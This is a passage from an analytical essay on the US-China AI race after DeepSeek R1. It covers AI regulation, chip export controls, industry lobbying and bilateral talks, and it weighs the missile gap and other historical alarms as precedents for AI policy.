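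Trump then pursued part of the same aim without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. According to the order, as quoted by Fortune (2026), American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The next month Sacks warned that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could make the United States lose the race. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a court or Congress removed them.

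California and New York both adopted stricter rules for AI developers after R1, contrary to the idea that it swept safety rules away. In September 2024, four months before R1, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's order. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

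### The fight over testing in 2026

The fear of losing to China had a clearer effect on federal testing of AI models. In May 2026 the White House prepared an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to examine frontier models before their release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, CyberScoop reported. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

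Sacks, who by then had left his official post as AI adviser, had reportedly attended briefings on the order and said he would not oppose it. He later told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026).

Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change of course to more powerful models that had "spooked some federal officials". The review period fell from 90 days to 30. A source told Axios that Sacks had obtained the shorter period and helped keep the testing voluntary. The order, as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), rules out its use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

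The race with China therefore weakened this restraint but did not prevent it. Before 2026, Trump had mostly removed federal AI rules. The new order gave the government a routine way to test models before release, though companies could refuse.

Sacks had some reason to worry about a 90-day wait. If the best Chinese model was about five months behind, a company that waited 90 days to release a finished model would lose about three fifths of its lead in public releases, while one that waited 30 days would lose a fifth. But companies often hold back their best models for months anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and testing could run during that time. A delayed release also would not stop a company from using the model internally to develop the next one.

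When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks repeated the argument he had made about R1. He called the model's scores "concerning" and said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and plans to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggests that he was responding to Anthropic, which had proposed in June that the government should be able to block models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks argued against regulation because America's lead was threatened, whereas two months earlier Trump had cited a comfortable lead as a reason for caution about regulation.

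### Tighter and looser chip controls

Both sides of the debate on export controls found support in R1. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it was too early to tell whether the controls worked. He told Meyer that they had so far cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

The Trump administration both loosened and tightened export controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce Biden's diffusion rule. Sacks, who wanted fewer controls, again described Chinese models as only three to six months behind, according to PC Gamer. The White House quickly clarified that he was referring to models and that it thought Chinese chips were still years behind.

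Dropping the rule may have created a loophole. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department said such sales had required a license since 2023 and issued guidance to make this clear.

The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. Phenomenal World (2025) described a broader shift from keeping American technology away from rivals to selling an "American AI technology stack" around the world. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

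Trade negotiations explain another reversal. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Trump agreed to suspend this "Affiliates Rule" as part of a trade deal with China, announced on 1 November (International Trade Insights, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, suspended it for one year. An administration that saw the controls chiefly as a weapon in an AI race would have been less willing to trade them away.

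In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and promised to consider them case by case. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and enough supply for American buyers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Schumer quoted Trump's own Justice Department against the sales: "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology". The department had issued that statement, about a smuggling case, on the same day Trump announced that he would allow the exports.

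Controls tightened again in 2026. In June the Commerce Department told an AI developer that it needed permission to give foreigners access to certain advanced models, even over the internet. The department had previously held that remote use of software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The largest tightening came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries." ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A data center abroad now needs a license to hold advanced American chips if it provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licenses for most sales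 of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

R1 is a poor explanation for a rule issued almost two years later, and a scandal at Nvidia is a better one. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule was issued, after scrutiny of his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But lawmakers had been trying to close the loophole for longer. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, notes that Representative Michael Lawler had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025 and that the House had passed it.

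In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under looser or stricter controls. They expect the American advantage to fall from about sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold in 2030 if Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers. Strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would raise it to twelvefold in 2027. With those measures, it could be anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold by 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself.

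### How companies used the China race

For years before R1, technology companies had been using China to argue for the policies they wanted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace this in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of the industry's lobbying. One of them summarized the evidence in *Transformer*.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate about the misuse of users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

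Military suppliers made a similar case for more spending. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's annual AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million contract in 2022. Wang may have been right about China's spending, but his company stood to gain if the United States spent more, much as Convair did in 1958.

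Large technology companies also cited China in opposing bills that would have limited their market power. Twelve former national security officials made the same case in a 2021 letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations that the industry funded or worked with. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had already described the "AI arms race" in its 2019 report as an increasingly popular idea, promoted most loudly by technology companies and the defense establishment.

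The closest parallel to Sacks's use of R1 is the 2024 campaign against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen later called R1 a Sputnik moment, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." After R1, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, using the rivalry to argue for faster data-center construction, more government use of AI and fewer copyright limits on training data. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) repeats WIRED's report that by May 2026 a group backed by people in the technology industry was paying influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat.

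This evidence shows that R1 did not create the argument, but it is much less informative about whether the argument worked. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. The companies also did not all want the same thing. Anthropic cited China in favor of tighter chip controls, while Nvidia said the United States would win by selling its technology to the world. Since lobbyists on opposing sides used the same argument, it cannot by itself explain which of them gets their way.

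A claim can also be true even if the people making it have an interest in it. The study argues that China is not really racing toward AGI, since AI+, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written elsewhere that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this conclusion and adds that China might start racing if it came to believe the story. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they do want to build AGI. A government can also find a rival's progress dangerous even if the rival has a goal other than AGI.

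Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls. The article criticizes those groups too, which makes bias toward them less likely.

Abiri asks whether deregulation would help even if the race were real. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if an American lead would last, if safety rules seriously slow companies down, and if the extra speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three conditions. He cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that such a short-lived lead does not justify giving up safeguards.

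Abiri's point about speed is sensible, but that gap comes from one way of comparing models, and China is further behind on other tests. His evidence that regulation can help innovation comes largely from environmental rules and may not apply to AI. A short lead could also matter a lot if AI begins to build its own successors. Rhodium describes this as the main disagreement over chip controls: Anthropic and its allies think a lead of months could become decisive, while Huang and others expect gradual effects.

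### The mobilization that did not happen

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who compared R1 with Sputnik in a Marginal Revolution post, thinks the United States mobilized far too little after R1. In his account, Sputnik led the country to triple the National Science Foundation's budget in a year, pass a new education law and create a space agency that eventually took almost 5% of federal spending. After R1, Trump proposed cutting the foundation's budget by 56% and that of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, by nearly 40%. Tabarrok also complains of attacks on universities, high tariffs and foreign scientists leaving the country.

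Tabarrok is right that R1 did not produce anything like the National Defense Education Act. In April 2025, Trump signed an order on AI in schools, but it mainly set up a task force and a student competition. The Genesis Mission helped some scientists, but the administration behind it wanted to spend much less on science overall.

Tabarrok's contrast is too sharp in places. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts for fiscal 2026, and the National Science Foundation's rapid growth began before Sputnik. Trump's quarrel with the universities also had little to do with DeepSeek, so the "retreat" came after R1 but was not much of a response to it. Tabarrok notes that large technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which he says exceeds the whole federal research budget. Private money may partly replace public money, though companies have less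 reason to pay for basic science or train students they may never employ.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments also began to negotiate about AI. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official versions of the agreement, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

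Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements from the talks.

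These are modest commitments, and neither country has agreed to limit what it builds, but they show that the two rivals could still accept some restraint. Earlier in 2026 Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. By November he was presenting an agreement with China as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, days after his department had written the rule that cut Chinese companies off from rented American chips.

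## Is the missile gap a fair precedent for AI?

Writers on AI often look to nuclear history for guidance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, for instance as a warning. People use the missile gap as such a warning. Language models and rockets work differently, but officials judging Chinese AI may be prone to the same mistakes as those who judged Soviet missiles.

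### The warning in three premises

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl published one version of the warning in 2022, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Taken together with later versions, it has three premises:

1. A rival's strength is uncertain when a country has to decide how to respond.
2. Many of the people who estimate or publicize that strength gain from alarm.
3. A country cannot undo a sprint once it discovers the error.

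If all three hold, a government should want strong evidence of a gap before it starts a crash program or gives up a restraint. How strong the evidence should be depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm of failing to act when it is real, and *C* the harm of acting when it is not. If acting would prevent *L*, it is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). The probability must therefore exceed 50% if the two harms are equal, but only 10% if *L* is nine times *C*.

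On the first premise, nobody knows *p* well. On the second, the *p* that officials hear is probably too high. On the third, *C* is larger than it looks, because the costs continue after the error is discovered. The calculation also ignores the half measures that governments can choose.

Belfield and Ruhl rely on two historical cases, the missile gap and the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who pressed for the American bomb project, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a sprint to build one. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American project consumed 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the project, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

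Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to sprint in 1942, given what they knew. The case is better evidence for the third premise. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Americans continued their project, partly because they were still at war with Japan, and tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

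Christopher Mouton's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (RAND, 2023) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. As nuclear war begins, an American general worries that the Soviets may have better mine shafts to shelter in. Mouton lists the gaps with China that Americans have feared more recently, in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, AI, cobalt and "agility". He considers none of them as absurd as the mine shaft gap, but he argues that a country that treats every gap as a threat to its survival cannot concentrate on the ones that matter.

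Abiri applies the warning to regulation. He argues that when each country drops its safety rules to keep up with the others, all of them become more vulnerable, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of AI. The last danger has no counterpart in the missile gap.

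Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans largely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and he calls it "the most dangerous fiction". An American sprint would raise *p* if it led China to believe the story and start racing.

### How well anyone can measure the rival

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. But there is less uncertainty about released models than there was about Soviet missiles in 1957, because analysts can test a Chinese model within days. The Bulletin article's concern that countries can easily fake advances in AI does not apply to R1, which anyone could download and run. It applies much better to secret military systems.

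The larger uncertainty is how much a better model helps an army. In 1961 a count of launchers nearly settled what the Soviets could do with their ICBMs, but no such number exists for AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for secret work. He cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If so, a lead of about five months between the best public models is weak evidence of which army has the better AI.

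Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official, makes a similar point in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Once models are good enough, he says, a three-month lead can disappear if the other side is better at using them in operations. This gives Americans reason to worry about slow adoption, but not to release new models faster.

Better intelligence could reduce some of the uncertainty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that any government project to build AGI should have a division that monitors China's chip smuggling, leading researchers and data-center electricity use. It warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before, and that a project would take more risks if it wrongly believed it was in a close race. Such monitoring might well reveal a huge data center, but would be much less likely to reveal a better training method,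 which is what made R1 surprising.

The rivals' achievements were real, since the R-7 flew and R1 solved hard mathematics problems. This is the obvious objection to the first premise, but Belfield and Ruhl do not deny such achievements. They warn about what people infer from them. A more serious objection is that uncertainty can lead people to underestimate a rival as well as overestimate one.

Analysts who remember only their last mistake may make the opposite one. After overestimating Soviet missiles in the missile gap, American intelligence for much of the 1960s underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy, as the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Two years later, the CIA let a group of outside hawks called Team B write a competing estimate of Soviet forces and aims, and they overestimated both. War on the Rocks now places Team B's work beside the missile gap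 in a long tradition of imaginary gaps.

Optimism about a rival's intentions can also do harm. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argues that after the Cold War American leaders expected trade to make China politically freer and were "far too slow" to notice that China had other aims. If that is right, testing Chinese models would not have corrected the mistake. Similarly, in 1960 analysts' assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted did more damage than their measurements did.

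### Who gains from alarm, and who pays for AI

The second premise is the main reason to expect overestimates. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's warnings about China with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Graylin says the loudest believers in a decisive race are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. Abiri also points to politicians, who like simple stories, and cites research by psychologist Daniel Kahneman and political scientist Jonathan Renshon suggesting that common mental biases favor hawkish policies. People may therefore inflate a threat even when they gain nothing from it.

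But those who want less confrontation can also have reasons to make China look strong. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and he wants narrower export controls. He puts the Chinese lag at two to three months, shorter than Epoch AI's estimates, and points out that the lag shrank while the United States was tightening the controls. Amodei, who wants tighter controls, gave a longer lag than most. Someone who discounted every alarming estimate would therefore have trusted Amodei's figure more than Graylin's, even though Amodei also had an interest in the answer.

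Testimony from people one might expect to favor a race is more useful. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has challenged the "AI arms race" story, most recently in the CNAS podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2025). He wants the military to adopt AI well, so his view probably doesn't come from complacency.

The best objection to the analogy is that AI companies sell to the public, whereas no company would have built the Atlas missile without a government contract. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AI is "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget". Hatz found that this is why scholars tend to avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, though some see one in AI's military uses. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, told the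 interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defense budget, and described the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI.

Chinese companies have commercial motives as well. According to Graylin, they compete with one another to survive, and neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He admits that the Chinese state can still direct the companies when it thinks an important national interest is at stake.

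Alarm in 1957 mainly led to more missiles, but if the fear of China disappeared, American companies would probably still build most of the models and data centers they are building now. The missile gap is therefore a poor guide to AI spending. It may be a better guide to restraints, because the government decides whether to require safety tests or allow chip sales abroad, and officials do cite China when they make those decisions.

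### What a sprint leaves behind

A country can undo some of what it does in a sprint, but not all of it. The Air Force retired its Atlas missiles within six years of deploying them, and a legislature can restore a safety law. Programs become harder to stop once jobs and political promises depend on them, which is partly why Kennedy's missile build-up continued after the gap was disproved. Nobody can take back knowledge that has spread or model weights that have been published.

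Abiri describes countries racing to press a button that they cannot "un-push", by which he means creating AGI that its makers cannot control. If that happened, there might be no later correction like the September 1961 estimate, and the premise would be truer of AI than it was of missiles. The likelihood of this is disputed, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043.

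Waiting can also have irreversible consequences if the rival takes a lead it never gives up. A country can also lose a real lead through theft. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a foreign state might steal the weights of an American model despite strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. People who favor racing can cite theft as a reason to protect American laboratories, but it is a weaker reason to go faster, because stolen research speeds up the rival too.

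Rivals can still show restraint during an arms race. American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis at the height of the Cold War, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The United States also told the Soviet Union about its electronic locks for nuclear weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have hurt Americans. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control in the same way, because no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI.

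Hatz describes two difficulties with this proposal. A study of nuclear safety cooperation found that sharing complex technology requires close contact and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. And in a mathematical model of technology races, spending on safety sometimes increased the danger because it encouraged competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the same model, races between closely matched competitors were especially dangerous. That is worrying for a contest with a lag of a few months, although the model shows only what could happen under its assumptions.

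### Two further alarms

Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which the feared lead did not exist. Their argument should also hold for an alarm that proved correct and for one about a mainly civilian technology.

#### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The alarm therefore followed an underestimate of Soviet progress, and the physical evidence for the test was excellent.

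On 30 October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. They thought America's atomic bombs would be an adequate reply even to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that countries pledge not to build one, since outsiders could probably detect a test.

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The government spent more than $1 billion on a new plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, to make nuclear material for the weapons. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, with a force of about 10 megatons, on 1 November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a much weaker bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a design comparable to the American one.

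The fear was justified, since Soviet physicists had started work on such a bomb before Truman's decision. But rushing to build one may still have been unnecessary. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 and still avoided falling dangerously behind. His argument can't be checked, and the pledge was never tried. The case shows that it is possible to argue for restraint without doubting a rival's strength, and that such doubt would have been the wrong argument in 1949.

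#### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented a plan for "fifth generation" computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project began in 1982 and was to last ten years. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could dominate the computer industry.

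That year DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years on faster computers and machine intelligence, including a self-driving army vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA officials already wanted a larger computing program, and Japan's plan helped them persuade Congress. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the total at $1 billion over ten years.

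The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. It had built computers that ran many operations in parallel, but few companies wanted them because ordinary machines had become fast and cheap. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free. The American program also failed to produce the promised machine intelligence, though it funded useful research on parallel computers and robot vision.

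Americans had overestimated this project, but they were right to see Japan as a serious competitor. Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide semiconductor sales in 1986, largely through memory chips rather than the product that had caused the alarm. The alarm was also fairly harmless, since the government mostly funded research and does not seem to have given up any important safeguard. Belfield and Ruhl allow that a mistaken sprint need not be dangerous.

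With these two cases added, the record does not show that alarms are usually false, and four or five famous episodes would be too few to show it anyway. The cases do suggest that the harm an alarm does depends only loosely on how wrong it is. The Japanese alarm was badly wrong but did little harm, while the alarm of 1949 was correct and led to weapons hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs.

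### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race usually rely on the size of *L*, the harm of falling behind. If *L* is large enough, even a small chance that China will win justifies a sprint. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes David Sacks making the general claim that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

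*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the most ambitious version of the argument that a lead in AI could be decisive, drawing on the writings of Dario Amodei, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In this version, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's better systems build still better ones and its lead grows. The leader then uses those systems to invent weapons and automate their production, until it is strong enough to disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

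Suppose China follows exactly the same path as the United States, five months behind. If the abilities of AI systems double every year, American systems are always about 1.3 times as capable as Chinese ones. If they double every month, American systems are 32 times as capable. Faster progress thus makes the five-month lead more valuable without making it last longer, and the leader would have to do something decisive with it before the follower caught up.

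The most frightening possibility is that the country with better AI might attack its rival's nuclear forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader might then build enough to make such an attack realistic. This was also the fear in 1959, and the question is again how many weapons would survive to strike back. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures would defeat such an attack even if superintelligent AI planned it.

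Prasad and Welch's case in *AI Race* does not depend on superintelligence. They compare AI to the naval race before the First World War, which, unlike a marathon, had no finish line, so Britain and Germany had to keep up with each other continually. They worry that if China drew level only briefly, Xi might see his best chance to take Taiwan and act before it passed. They also expect the country with better AI to grow faster, which would decide a long war.

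Their examples partly undermine their argument. Britain stayed ahead of Germany in battleships, but the two still went to war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, as they note, because its leaders expected their position to get worse. China would be in a similar position if its leaders saw the United States gaining a permanent lead. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries falling behind in a race to superintelligence regularly went to war. A large American lead could therefore deter an attack or provoke one, depending on whether Chinese leaders thought they could tolerate it.

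Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI safe, whereas one with a rival close behind cannot risk a pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in the problem of controlling superintelligence. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger with a clear commitment to slow down at some point, because a leader can otherwise always find a reason to keep its whole lead.

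Accepting that AI could bring permanent dominance also means accepting a higher *C*, the harm of an unnecessary sprint. If AI may soon be powerful enough for a five-month lead to decide the fate of countries, losing control of it could be catastrophic for everyone. Hendrycks and two co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control to avoid coming second, much as some Cold War Americans preferred nuclear war to communism. Someone who expects AI to be just a very useful technology has less reason to fear losing control or coming second.

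Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of the case for racing. Amadori and colleagues quote him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China is already racing for such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues agree, and note that neither country yet imposes the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They see Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that even the United States is not racing consistently.

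Whether the story becomes self-fulfilling now depends partly on how Chinese leaders interpret American behavior. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped convince Americans that they were behind, although he had almost nothing to back them up. Trump has more to back up his boasts about AI. In September 2026, the month he received Xi in Washington, American newspapers were quoting his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
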